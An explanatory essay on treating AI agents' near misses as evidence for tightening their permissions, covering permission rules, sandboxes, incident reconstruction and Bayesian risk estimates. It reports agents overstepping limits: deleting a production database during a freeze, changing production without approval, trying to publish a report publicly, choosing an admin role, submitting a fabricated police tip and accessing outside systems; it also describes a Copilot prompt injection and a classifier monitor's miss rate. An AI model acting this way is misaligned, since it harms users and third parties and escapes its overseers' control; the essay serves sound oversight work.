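# Near misses as evidence for changing what AI agents are allowed to do

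## What counts as a near miss, and what a permission controls

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Industries such as aviation, nuclear power and chemicals collect near-miss reports because they reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for people under limited supervision, now have near misses too. After each one, a user or an organization has to decide whether the agent should keep the permissions it had.

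Suppose a company lets an agent tidy its cloud storage, and the agent deletes a folder that it mistakes for old test data. The folder happens to be empty, so the company loses nothing. Should the agent go on deleting folders without asking? It made a real mistake, but an agent that may never delete anything is not much use for tidying.

### Delegating to an agent

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that takes in information about its surroundings, decides with some independence what to do, and acts to reach a goal set by a user. The storage example is possible because agents act. If a chatbot mislabels a folder as test data, the result is a wrong sentence that a reader can check, but an agent that makes the same error can delete the folder. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) adds that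 agents pursue goals over many steps and can directly affect the operating system and any connected services, so a full description of an agent normally includes its permissions.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as transferring the authority to carry out a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) holds that responsibility and accountability should move with the authority, and that both sides need clear roles and boundaries. An instruction like "tidy the storage" transfers authority but leaves the boundaries almost entirely open. It doesn't specify whether tidying includes deleting, or what marks a folder as test data. Older automation worked from a fixed set of actions, but an agent has to interpret vague instructions, which, as *Babysitting AI Agents* points out, gives it more discretion over how to do the task.

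Whoever sets up the agent also decides how much it does between human checks. Wang and colleagues studied 695 documented incidents and concluded that this choice largely determines what a person can see, stop or undo when an agent fails. The same model on the same task can fail differently under different settings. This is useful to the storage company, which probably cannot retrain the model but can change the settings the same day.

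### What a permission controls

A permission is a rule that determines whether an agent can take a kind of action freely, only after asking, or never. Anthropic calls these allow, ask and deny rules in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a deny rule always overrides an allow rule. An ask rule produces an approval prompt, which is a request for a person to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. The storage agent was evidently allowed to delete without asking. Under an ask rule, an employee would have seen the folder's name and could have objected.

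Every such rule has a scope. A deny rule can remove a whole tool or block only certain uses of it. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that blocks the delete command `rm` but allows the rest of the command line. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes further ways to narrow a delegation. The agent's authority may hold only under a stated condition, such as within a region, or only until a set time. It may require approval from several people, and there may be a limit on how far one agent can pass it on to others. According to the paper, restricting the resources an agent can reach is also easier than restricting everything it might do. The company could more easily confine the agent to one folder of test data than list every command that can destroy a file.

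A credential is a key or token that identifies an agent to a service and determines what the service lets it do. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a credential that lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. A storage token could similarly allow deletions in one folder until Friday. Problems arise when an agent runs with the credentials of the person who launched it. Wang and colleagues describe a case involving Kiro, an agent made by Amazon, which was running with an engineer's elevated access when it set out to fix a bug. Kiro changed a production system without the usual approval from two people, and an AWS cloud service in mainland China was down for about thirteen hours.

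A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits which files and network connections a program can reach. Lecture slides from UT Austin sort all these controls by two questions, what the agent can touch and when it must ask, and a sandbox determines what it can touch. According to a guide from the University of Vermont, Claude Code checks its permission rules inside its own process before a tool runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on each command and every process the command starts. So a rule against `rm` doesn't stop a Python script from deleting the same folder, but a sandbox with no write access to the folder stops both `rm` and the script. The sandbox does not govern Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files, so permission rules have to cover that tool.

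A safeguard is anything designed to prevent or limit harm, such as a sandbox. A backup is also a safeguard, although it doesn't restrict the agent. The agent can still delete the folder, but the company can restore it.

Telling the agent in its prompt to leave important files alone affects what the model tries to do but, as Anthropic stresses, does not change what the program allows. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a founder's production database during what the agent later described as "an active code and action freeze". The freeze, whatever form it took, did not block the command.

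### Near misses, harm events and precursors

The Replit deletion was a harm event, meaning that the damage occurred. In both that case and the deletion of the empty folder, an agent destroyed something it should not have. The error or overreach that a near miss and a harm event share is called the precursor. van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real (2026), in *Close Calls in Cyberspace*, report a similar idea from safety science, where a near miss follows nearly the same sequence as an accident with a few elements missing. In the case of the empty folder, the missing element is the files. Usage is not settled, though, and Woodier et al. found debate across industries over whether "precursor" and "close call" are just other names for a near miss. Keeping the precursor separate from the event is useful because the company can work on how its agent identifies test data regardless of how any particular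 deletion turned out.

Deleting this empty folder could not have hurt anyone, so "could have caused harm" has to mean that the same behavior could have caused harm if circumstances it did not depend on had been different. SafetyStratus' *Near Misses Part 1* (2024), a software vendor's guide, quotes a test of this kind from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, based on whether "a slight shift in time or position" could easily have led to damage or injury. For the storage agent, the shift might be to a week earlier, when the folder still had files in it, or to a neighboring folder. The agent deleted the folder because it took it for test data, and it would have done the same to a full one. If it had listed the contents first and deleted the folder only because it was empty, a full folder would have survived, and the case for calling the event a near miss would be weak.

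Definitions of a near miss differ mainly in what may have prevented the harm. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) use a broad definition, consistent with much of safety science, that covers any event that could have resulted in harm but did not, "generally due to some circumstances beyond the system's control". Their example is a political deepfake that social media platforms remove before it spreads, but an event in which luck prevented the harm would also count.

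In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) define near misses more strictly. The event must carry a "nontrivial expectation" of disaster, and it must be chance that averts the disaster. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) had already tied the concept to events in which chance helped to avert failure. The empty folder fits this definition, but a deletion that a reliable sandbox blocked does not, because chance had no part in it. The narrow definition suits research on how people judge danger after a lucky escape.

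Bair and colleagues (2017), cited by van Steen and colleagues, instead define a cyber near miss as an event that falls short of a full incident because some controls worked and contained the damage. Taken strictly, this definition excludes the empty folder, where no control did anything. The European Union's NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law, includes both cases, whether the threat to data or services was successfully prevented or did not materialize.

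The broad definition is the better starting point for decisions about permissions, provided it keeps two cases distinct. In a chance near miss, only luck prevented the harm. In a stopped near miss, a safeguard or a person blocked the action or undid it in time. The empty folder is a chance near miss, so it gives no evidence that the company's protections work. If the sandbox had refused the deletion, the company would have seen the same error and also evidence that the sandbox worked. Safety professionals sometimes speak of "vulnerable" and "resilient" near misses, which AIHA, an association for occupational health and safety, presents mostly as ways of seeing an event. The distinction between chance and stopped near misses depends instead on facts, such as whether a sandbox blocked a command.

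The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, sorts events by whether harm occurred. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event that leads to actual harm, and an AI hazard as one that could plausibly lead to an incident. It explicitly classes near misses as hazards. Financial harm counts as harm to property, so a costly loss of company files would be an incident. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* applies the same terms to news reports, which are unlikely to cover the deletion of an empty folder.

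Researchers who test agents have recently given "near miss" another meaning, which *PolicyGuide* (2026) adopts from Rabinovich and colleagues. In this sense, a near miss occurs when an agent reaches the right result but changes some data without first making a check that the policy requires. For example, an agent might refund the right customer without looking up the order. Among successful runs with a common agent design called ReAct, 25.4% of the changes in airline tasks and 47.6% of those in retail tasks lacked a required check. These figures show how many precursors a tester would overlook by grading results alone, but not how close anyone came to harm, since many skipped checks may protect against very little.

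The table applies the definitions to the storage example and to two variants of it, in which the folder holds customer invoices.

| Definition | Empty folder deleted | Sandbox blocks deletion of the invoices | Invoices deleted, no backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and Heim | Near miss | Near miss | Harm event |
| Tinsley and colleagues | Near miss | Not a near miss if the sandbox is reliable | Disaster, if the loss is grave enough |
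| Bair and colleagues | Not a near miss, read strictly | Near miss | Incident |
| NIS2 Directive | Near miss | Near miss | Incident |
| Perset and Aranda (OECD) | AI hazard | AI hazard | AI incident |
| *PolicyGuide* | Near miss if the agent skipped a required check and the task still passes | Not a near miss, since no change took place | Not a near miss, since the task failed |

### Untriggered flaws and trivial errors

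Suppose the deletion had never happened, and an administrator noticed that the agent's credential could delete anything in the company's storage. That is worth fixing, but it is not a near miss, because nothing has happened yet. Wei and Heim define a hazard as a set of conditions or capabilities that enables a system to cause harm. A hazard becomes a situation once the system is in an environment where it could cause that harm. They call both "issues" and reserve "incident" for near misses and harm events. The OECD's definition of "hazard" is broader and covers circumstances as well as events, so it includes both the overbroad credential and the mistaken deletion.

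Wei and Heim's narrower sense of "hazard" is more helpful to the company. In a near miss, the company observes the agent doing what a flaw only shows it could do. Testers usually find flaws by probing a system before anything goes wrong, while near misses usually turn up in use. If the administrator already knew about the credential, the deletion mostly adds information about how often the agent will misuse it. If nobody knew, the deletion also reveals the flaw.

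At the other extreme, some errors are too small to have hurt anyone. Suppose the agent deletes a cache of thumbnail images that the storage software rebuilds within a minute. A slight shift in time would not have made that harmful, so it doesn't meet Tinsley and colleagues' requirement of a "nontrivial expectation" of disaster. But whether an error is trivial depends on what the agent can reach and how the precursor is described. Mistaking a folder for test data is trivial in a sandbox full of disposable copies but serious when the agent has a credential for the live storage. The same action may sound harmless when described as "deletes thumbnails" and worrying when described as "deletes folders without checking whose they are."

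Blocked actions are also hard to classify. If a near miss occurs every time an employee refuses a deletion that an agent proposes at an approval prompt, the term soon covers ordinary work. Van Steen and colleagues offer a partial answer by counting an automatic block as a near miss when it was the final or nearly final barrier. They concede that the line between a normal event, an anomaly and a thwarted attack is often unclear in cybersecurity, and it is no clearer for agents.

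### Two questions for the company

The company needs to judge how much it has learned from the deletion about how often the agent misidentifies folders, and how often such a mistake would destroy something of value. It also needs to decide what to change. It can choose among rules, scopes, credentials and sandboxes, each of which causes interruptions or makes the agent less useful. A tightening is any change that narrows what the agent may do or adds a check before it acts.

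The company might learn a lot from a near miss without needing to tighten the agent's permissions. If it discovers that the agent misidentifies one folder in five, it might still leave the permissions alone because the agent only works on disposable copies. It might also learn almost nothing from a single deletion and tighten the permissions anyway. If the agent never needs to delete anything outside the test folder, a rule limiting its deletions to that folder would have been sensible before the mistake, and the near miss only drew attention to the missing rule.

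## Establishing what prevented the harm

The storage company lost nothing because the folder was empty, but that only partly explains why there was no harm. Someone might have moved the files out the day before, or the agent might have looked inside first and would have left the folder alone if it had been full. Even if the folder had been full, a nightly backup might have saved the files. These possibilities call for different responses, and the company has to reconstruct the event to tell which are true.

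To reconstruct a near miss, the company first preserves the records and puts the events in order. It then identifies the precursor and lists everything that stood between the error and damage. It classifies each item as a safeguard, a catch by a person, a way of undoing the action, or luck. Finally, it changes one circumstance at a time and works out what would have happened.

### Preserving the records

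Someone should pause the agent and copy the records before anyone repairs anything, since restoring the folder or running the task again can overwrite evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the records investigators need into three groups. Activity logs contain all the model's inputs and outputs, including the prompts, the material it read, its written reasoning and its actions. They also cover the scaffolding, the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools. System documentation identifies the exact version of the model, its settings and any recent changes. Tool records describe what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before and after.

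The storage company may depend most on the tool records, which here are the storage service's own. If the agent never looked inside the folder, its activity log can't show that the folder was empty. The company should also save a copy of the permission rules and note which backups existed that day, because the rules may change and old backups expire.

Logs also expire. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. They recommend keeping logs longer when incidents are more likely or could be more serious, such as when an agent can make purchases from a user's account. A company whose provider keeps nothing has to log the agent's actions itself.

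### Timeline and precursor

The timeline should be based on these records, not the agent's own account. If an employee asks the agent why it deleted the folder, the model generates a new answer, which may give a plausible reason that played no part in the deletion. Reasoning that the model wrote during the task is better evidence, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the process that produced the action. A timestamped request to delete a folder, with the storage service's reply, is evidence of what happened that doesn't depend on the model's explanation.

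The agent's explanation is still worth keeping as a hypothesis to check against the log. If the agent claims to have confirmed that the folder was empty, the log should contain a request for the folder's contents before the deletion. Whether that request is there largely determines whether the event was a near miss.

A useful timeline starts well before the error, with who gave the agent its credential and who last edited its instructions. It also records what the agent did after the error and when a person first noticed.

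The company can then name the precursor. "Deleted the folder old-test-3" is too narrow, since that will never happen again, and "made a mistake" is too broad. "Deleted a folder because of its name, without checking its contents or owner" describes something the agent could repeat elsewhere. The description should leave out the outcome. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example from Paeth and colleagues in which the same model of self-driving vehicle has two accidents with similar injuries, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign. A database that sorts accidents by harm would probably group them, although they need different repairs.

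### Why the agent made the error

Ezell and colleagues draw on the study of human error in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes, for their framework of three types of cause. They intend it for hazards as well as incidents, so it applies to near misses.

System factors come from how developers built the agent, and they stay the same wherever it runs. They include the training data, the training methods, the scaffolding and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Contextual factors are specific to a particular use of the agent, such as a vague task, a tool with too much access, or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent handled its inputs, and the framework divides them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. "Cognitive" here refers to visible faults in behavior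 and doesn't imply that the agent thinks as a person does.

In the storage example, the agent may have overlooked a list of files (observation) or taken "old" in the folder's name to mean disposable (understanding). It may have chosen to delete when archiving would have been enough (decision-making), or sent the command to the wrong folder (execution). Each error has earlier causes. The instruction to "tidy the storage" didn't define test data, and the credential covered folders that the task didn't require. There may also be a system factor, such as a standing instruction to finish tasks without asking questions.

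The cognitive error is closest to the event, so investigators usually find it first and may be tempted to stop there. The company would then tell the agent to be more careful with folder names but leave the vague task and the broad credential in place, where they could contribute to a different mistake. Sometimes no single cause explains what happened. After an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI concluded that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination.

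Every cause has causes of its own, so a practical place to stop tracing them is at the ones somebody can change. The company can reword the task and replace the credential today. It can report a suspected fault in the model's training to the developer, but it shouldn't wait for a new model before making its own changes.

Ezell and colleagues also show how little outsiders can establish without the records. In 2025, security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but nobody can tell from public information whether Copilot failed to separate the hidden instructions from the user's requests or recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. Without the logs, an outsider cannot judge whether the fix addressed the right fault.

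### What stood between the error and damage

The causes explain why the agent made a mistake, but not why the mistake was harmless. To explain why it was harmless, the company needs a list of its defenses. The psychologist James Reason compared an organization's defenses to slices of Swiss cheese standing one behind another. Every slice has holes, which open, close and move over time, and an accident happens when an error passes through a hole in every slice. Some holes are active failures, such as an employee approving a prompt without reading it. Others are latent conditions, weaknesses that designers or managers created long before the error, such as the storage agent's overly broad credential.

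Under Reason's model, the case of the empty folder looks worse than it does at first. The error got through every defense that could have stopped the deletion, and nothing was lost only because the folder was empty.

The list should include the defenses that failed and any that the event never reached. In the storage example, the instruction to remove only test data failed, and the permission rule allowed deletion without asking. The folder was empty, so the nightly backup wasn't needed.

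Each item on the list then gets one of four labels: safeguard, human catch, reversibility, or luck. A safeguard is a control that worked as its designers intended, such as a sandbox that refused a command. A human catch means a person noticed in time. It helps to record whether noticing was that person's job, because a reviewer will probably look again next time, while a colleague who happened to glance at the screen may not. Reversibility means someone could undo the action. Backups belong here rather than under safeguards, because they help only if somebody notices the loss before they expire. Luck covers everything else, including the fact that the folder was empty.

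Although the backup is on this list, it did nothing on the day, and the company avoided harm by luck. The backup is also untested, because nobody has established that it included the folder or that the files would have opened afterward. The company can find out by restoring a neighboring folder from it.

### Changing one circumstance at a time

Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for the insurance industry, recommends looking for ways that past events could have turned out worse. This is called downward counterfactual analysis. People think more readily about how a bad event could have gone better, and after a lucky escape they may not think about alternatives at all.

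The method starts from the actual event and changes one thing that could easily have been different. If the folder had held last year's invoices, the agent would have deleted them, because it never looked inside. The backup might then have saved them. If the deletion had also happened just before a long holiday, the backup might have expired before anyone noticed. Each change tests a defense, and the process continues until a change leads to serious damage or a defense reliably prevents it.

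Considering the removal of one factor at a time can mislead when either of two factors would have prevented the harm. Suppose the folder was empty and the backup works. Without the backup, the company would still have lost nothing because the folder was empty. If the folder had been full, the company could have restored the files. Neither factor seems to have made a difference until the company considers removing both and sees that nothing else would have prevented the loss. It should also check whether a single fault could remove both. If the agent's credential can delete backups as well as folders, the backup is a much weaker defense than it looks on the list.

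The records help stop people from using this method to turn any event into a catastrophe by adding enough bad luck. If 180 of the 200 folders in the agent's working area contained files, then a full folder was the normal case and the empty one was the exception. Counts like this also go into the calculation of risk. Woo's method is meant to cover rare disasters too, which may not appear in any record, so the company should list those separately. They can expose a weak defense even when nobody can say how likely they are.

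A company can rerun an agent's near miss, unlike an aircraft's. It can copy the storage into a sandbox, put files in the folder, give the agent the same task and see whether it deletes the files. It should do this many times, because a model can respond differently to the same input. Ezell and colleagues note that a faithful reconstruction needs the same model version and settings, and sometimes the developer's help. This is another reason to record the version and settings on the first day, before the provider replaces the model.

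### Three actions that an automated check stopped

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default way of supervising Claude Code for most of its individual and team subscribers. The check is a classifier that reviews each action the agent proposes and blocks those it rates as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions the check stopped inside the company.

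In the first case, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When that failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked this, and the program asked the user what to do. In the second, during a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and prepared deletions that would have stopped training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In the third, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, but it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

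All three are stopped near misses, but they were not equally close to causing damage. Publishing the report would have exposed it at once, and deleting it later would not have helped if someone had already copied it. The damage from stopping the training jobs would have depended on how recently each had saved its progress. The administrative role would have caused harm only if an agent or an intruder had then misused it.

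The leaked report is also a case where the first cause explains too little. The failed upload set off the attempt to publish, but the precursor was that the agent responded to the failure of its approved route by choosing a substitute that exposed the report to the public. If Anthropic had only repaired the drive and closed the case, any other failed upload could have set off the same behavior.

These cases are evidence that the classifier can work, though Anthropic picked them for a post that promotes it. They don't show how often it misses dangerous commands, and in the company's own controlled test it let through about one in nine. The post also doesn't describe the company's other defenses, so readers can't tell whether the cluster's own access rules would have blocked the mass shutdown or the classifier was the last defense. A full reconstruction would test this by running the blocked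 command on a disposable copy of the cluster with the classifier turned off.

The investigator should also look at what the agent did after the block. Anthropic reports that in all three cases Claude either found a safer way to proceed or checked with the user. An agent that looks for another route after being blocked could instead find a more dangerous one.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

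On July 18, 2026, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this along with other kinds of unintended action, such as running commands on an outside organization's server and accessing data available only for a fee. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

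Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an automated test in which the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, though the page didn't describe a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't mention forms in general.

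Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. If the company had kept its test logs for only 30 days, it would have deleted the transcript six weeks before the discovery. The police say Anthropic told them on October 7, while Anthropic says it was October 8. The difference matters little here, but it is a reason to record the source of every date in a timeline.

The evidence was also in two places. Anthropic's transcript showed that the model had sent the tip, but not what happened afterward. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it.

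| What stood between the tip and a misdirected investigation | What happened | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | They didn't rule out submitting forms | Safeguard with a gap |
| Anthropic's monitoring | It didn't find the tip for 72 days | Safeguard that failed to act in time |
| The spam marking | It kept the tip from investigators | Safeguard or luck, still unexplained |
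| An investigator's judgment | No investigator saw the tip | Possible human catch, untested |
| Withdrawing the tip | Nobody at Anthropic knew there was anything to withdraw | Reversibility, unused |

The third row determines whether this was a chance near miss or a stopped one. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that officials did not explain why the tip went to spam. If the website filters out automated messages, a safeguard worked. But if the filter caught the tip for an incidental reason, such as its empty contact fields, a similar tip with a name on it might have reached a detective.

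When making decisions about the agent, Anthropic should treat the outcome as luck until someone explains it. The company did not run the filter and had no reason to count on it. The test also chose its pages at random, so the model could just as easily have reached a form with no filter, perhaps one for reporting a medical emergency or child abuse. Whether the police can trust their filter is a separate question, and they would learn more about that by sending it test messages.

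It is also debatable whether the event was entirely harmless. False information entered a police website's records, and officials had to spend time dealing with it. The department found no sign of a breach but insisted that this did not make the fabrication less serious. "Near miss" fits the larger harm that was avoided, a murder investigation following a false lead. A good reconstruction separately lists the smaller harms that did occur.

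The gap in the instructions was only one cause. Ezell and colleagues would call it a contextual factor, along with the decision to give a model live access to randomly chosen pages. Anthropic tentatively interprets the model as producing example content for its task rather than trying to deceive anyone, which suggests that it failed to distinguish an exercise from a real submission. Adding a line to the instructions would fill the gap but may not be enough, because Fortune also reports a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

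Anthropic did more than reword the instructions. According to Bot Mutiny, the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". It moved some public evaluations offline, stopped running others, and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It also built tools that blocked all the disclosed cases in its tests. The company is changing how it trains its models too, but concedes that training alone is not yet sufficient.

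Cutting off live access is the strongest of these measures for the time being, because a model without a connection can't reach a police website however it interprets its task. The new blocking tools are harder to judge. They should at least stop the known cases, but that would be little evidence that they work on a form or website nobody at Anthropic thought of. Anthropic also holds the logs and has an interest in what they contain. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but argued that it underscored the need for independent verification.

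### Looking for damage that nobody reported

The police did not complain about the tip for more than two months because they didn't know it existed. A lack of complaints from the people an agent might have harmed is weak evidence that it harmed nobody, and the first search of the records may not be much stronger evidence.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that had to be repeated. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly closed test to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have been online, and found three incidents. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, it found a set that the search had missed, including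 one transcript with a fourth incident, from January. These incidents were more serious than near misses, but a search for near misses can miss cases in the same way.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding known cases again is a useful test of a search, but it can't show that the search would catch an unfamiliar kind of case.

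The limit on severity is also easy to overlook. Anthropic's September 9 result did not mean that nothing else had gone wrong. When Anthropic published it, the false tip was already more than seven weeks old and nobody at the company had found it. The two reports are consistent because Anthropic considers the October cases significantly less severe.

The storage company can make a similar search in an afternoon. An employee happened to notice one deletion, but the storage service's log lists every folder the agent has deleted, and someone can compare each one with the backups. Suppose the agent has deleted forty folders, and three of them held files that nobody has missed yet. Those three deletions are stopped near misses if the company restores the files before anyone needs them, but if the backups have already expired, they are harm events that predate the empty folder that started the investigation.

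## Revising the estimate of risk

The storage company has established that its agent deleted a folder without checking the contents, and that only luck prevented a loss. It now has to estimate how likely the agent is to do real damage in future. Employees may take the mistake as proof that the agent is unsafe, or the lack of damage as proof that the arrangement works. Both facts are relevant, but the company still has to work out how much one deletion should change its estimate.

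### Splitting the risk in two

Let r be the rate of precursors, the chance that the agent makes this kind of error on any one task, and let h be the chance that such an error causes harm. The risk of harm per task is then r × h. If the agent deletes a wrong folder once in 1,000 tasks, and half of those deletions destroy something of value, the company should expect about one harmful deletion in 2,000 tasks.

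The empty folder moves the estimates of r and h in opposite directions. Because the agent made the error, r is probably higher than the company had thought, but h may be lower because the error did no damage. *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004), from the National Academy of Engineering, credits this observation to Vicki Bier and Ali Mosleh, who in 1990 called such events "inherently ambiguous" because each is a sign of both safety and danger.

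Estimating r and h separately makes the disagreement easier to settle, though it doesn't remove the ambiguity. The best guide to r is the agent's log, while the best guide to h is the contents of the storage. The remedies also differ, since clearer instructions lower r and a working backup lowers h.

### Updating with a Beta distribution

Bayesian updating is a rule for changing an estimate when new evidence arrives. The company starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible value of r. It multiplies each probability by how likely the evidence would be if that value were correct, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. The rescaled probabilities are called the posterior. The risk analyst Stan Kaplan applied this method to near misses in 1990, using the space shuttle as an example.

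Suppose the company considers only two error rates, one in 10,000 tasks and one in 500, and gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. An agent with the low rate has a 4.8% chance of making exactly one error in 500 tasks, and an agent with the high rate has a 36.8% chance. Multiplying each chance by the initial probability of that rate gives 0.043 for the low rate and 0.037 for the high one. Rescaling these to sum to 100% gives 54% and 46%, so a single error has raised the probability of the high rate from 10% to 46%.

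In reality r could take any value between 0 and 1, so we use a Beta distribution as the prior. Two numbers, a and b, determine its shape. The plausibility of each value of r is proportional to rᵃ⁻¹(1 − r)ᵇ⁻¹, and the average is a / (a + b). For a given r, the probability of k errors in n tasks is proportional to rᵏ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying the two expressions adds the exponents, so the posterior is another Beta distribution, Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

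The company adds the number of errors to a and the number of clean tasks to b, so the starting values of a and b act like counts from earlier experience. Beta(1, 999), for example, has the same weight as 1,000 earlier tasks with one error among them.

### One wrong deletion in 500 tasks

Suppose the agent has completed 500 tasks, and its only error was deleting the empty folder. The manager trusted the agent and started with a prior of Beta(0.1, 999.9), an average of one error in 10,000 tasks. The administrator started with Beta(1, 999), an average of one in 1,000.

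After the deletion, the manager's distribution is Beta(1.1, 1,498.9), and its average rises from 0.0001 to 0.00073. The administrator's is Beta(2, 1,498), and its average rises only from 0.001 to 0.00133.

Neither of them knows anything about h, so both start with Beta(1, 1), which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible and has an average of one half. A harmless error changes this to Beta(1, 2), with an average of one third. A harmful error would have changed it to Beta(2, 1), with an average of two thirds. If r and h are independent, multiplying their averages gives the total risk.

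| Estimate | Manager | Administrator |
|---|---|---|
| r before the 500 tasks | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| r after one error | 0.00073 | 0.00133 |
| Risk per task before | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |
| Risk per task if the folder was empty | 0.00024 (4.9 times as high) | 0.00044 (11% lower) |
| Risk per task if the folder held files | 0.00049 (9.8 times as high) | 0.00089 (78% higher) |

The manager's estimate jumps because little experience supported it. Beta(0.1, 999.9) puts more than half of its probability on error rates below one in a million tasks, and an agent with a rate that low would almost never make an error in its first 500 tasks. The administrator had expected half an error in 500 tasks, so seeing one was hardly surprising.

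The manager still ends up with the lower estimate. The size of a revision depends on how wrong someone's expectations were, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous the agent is. The company should base permissions on the final estimates, which started a factor of ten apart and now differ by less than a factor of two.

### How much the outcome should matter

The administrator's estimate of total risk fell by 11% over the 500 tasks because 499 of them went well. If the deletion came last, those clean tasks had already lowered the estimate to 0.00033, and the deletion then raised it by a third, to 0.00044. The overall reduction therefore doesn't support the view that a harmless mistake is good news.

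A single harmless error can lower the estimate of total risk, but only when the company knows the error rate, r, much better than the chance that an error does harm, h. Suppose it had recorded 20 wrong deletions in 20,000 tasks but never checked whether they did damage. One more error, this one harmless, would raise r by about 5% and lower h by a third, so the estimate would fall by about 30%. But the company could look up what was in the other 20 folders, which would be far better evidence about h.

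If the company already knows h, the chance that a wrong deletion destroys something, its estimate of risk doesn't depend on whether the deleted folder was empty. If 180 of the 200 folders contain files, as in the earlier example, and there is no backup, h is about 0.9. The manager's estimate of total risk becomes 0.00066 and the administrator's 0.0012. Counting the folders nearly triples the manager's estimate, which was 0.00024 when based on a single outcome.

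So the outcome deserves weight as evidence only to the extent that the company is unsure about h, and the company can often reduce that uncertainty in an afternoon. A harmful error might also deserve more weight for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as fairness to the people it hurt.

Many harmless errors in a row can lower h considerably and still leave a serious risk. The National Academy of Engineering recounts that insulating foam struck the space shuttle on 65 of the 79 missions for which photographs were available. NASA came to regard the strikes as normal, until one led to the loss of Columbia in 2003. If 65 harmless strikes are the only evidence and the prior is Beta(1, 1), the estimate of h falls to 1/67, or about 1.5%. But strikes happened on about 82% of missions, so the risk was still about one lost shuttle in 80 flights. A different prior would give a different figure, but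 if each strike had a 1% chance of being fatal, the chance of 65 harmless strikes in a row would still be about 50%.

The assumption that r and h are independent also needs checking. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) points out that a safety system can have a different chance of failing under normal conditions than during an accident, so an analyst needs a prior that links the two. In the storage example, the agent probably misidentifies old, abandoned folders more often than active ones. If abandoned folders are also more often empty, 0.9 is too high, because h is the chance of harm among the folders the agent gets wrong, not among all folders. r and h may also share a common cause. An agent that never looks inside a folder makes more errors and also misses its last opportunity to notice that the files matter. When r and h rise together, multiplying their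 averages understates the risk.

### When a safeguard stopped the deletion

Suppose instead that the agent tried to delete the folder of customer invoices and the sandbox blocked the deletion. The estimate of r should rise as much as it did for the empty folder, since the agent made the same error in the same number of tasks. But the evidence about h is different, because the event tested a safeguard.

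To use that evidence, the company can split h into the chance that the folder holds something valuable and the chance that the sandbox fails to protect it. Suppose its prior for the sandbox's failure rate is Beta(1, 9), an average of 10%. One successful block changes this to Beta(1, 10), an average of 9.1%, so the sandbox deserves slightly more trust than before. But the agent deserves less, so with the value of the folders held fixed, the administrator's total risk still rises by about 21%, and the manager's rises to 6.7 times its previous level.

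The company should record these two changes separately, because the failure rate is a property of the sandbox and r is a property of the agent. If the company later gives the agent a job outside the sandbox, the successful block is no reason to expect safety there, but the higher estimate of r still applies.

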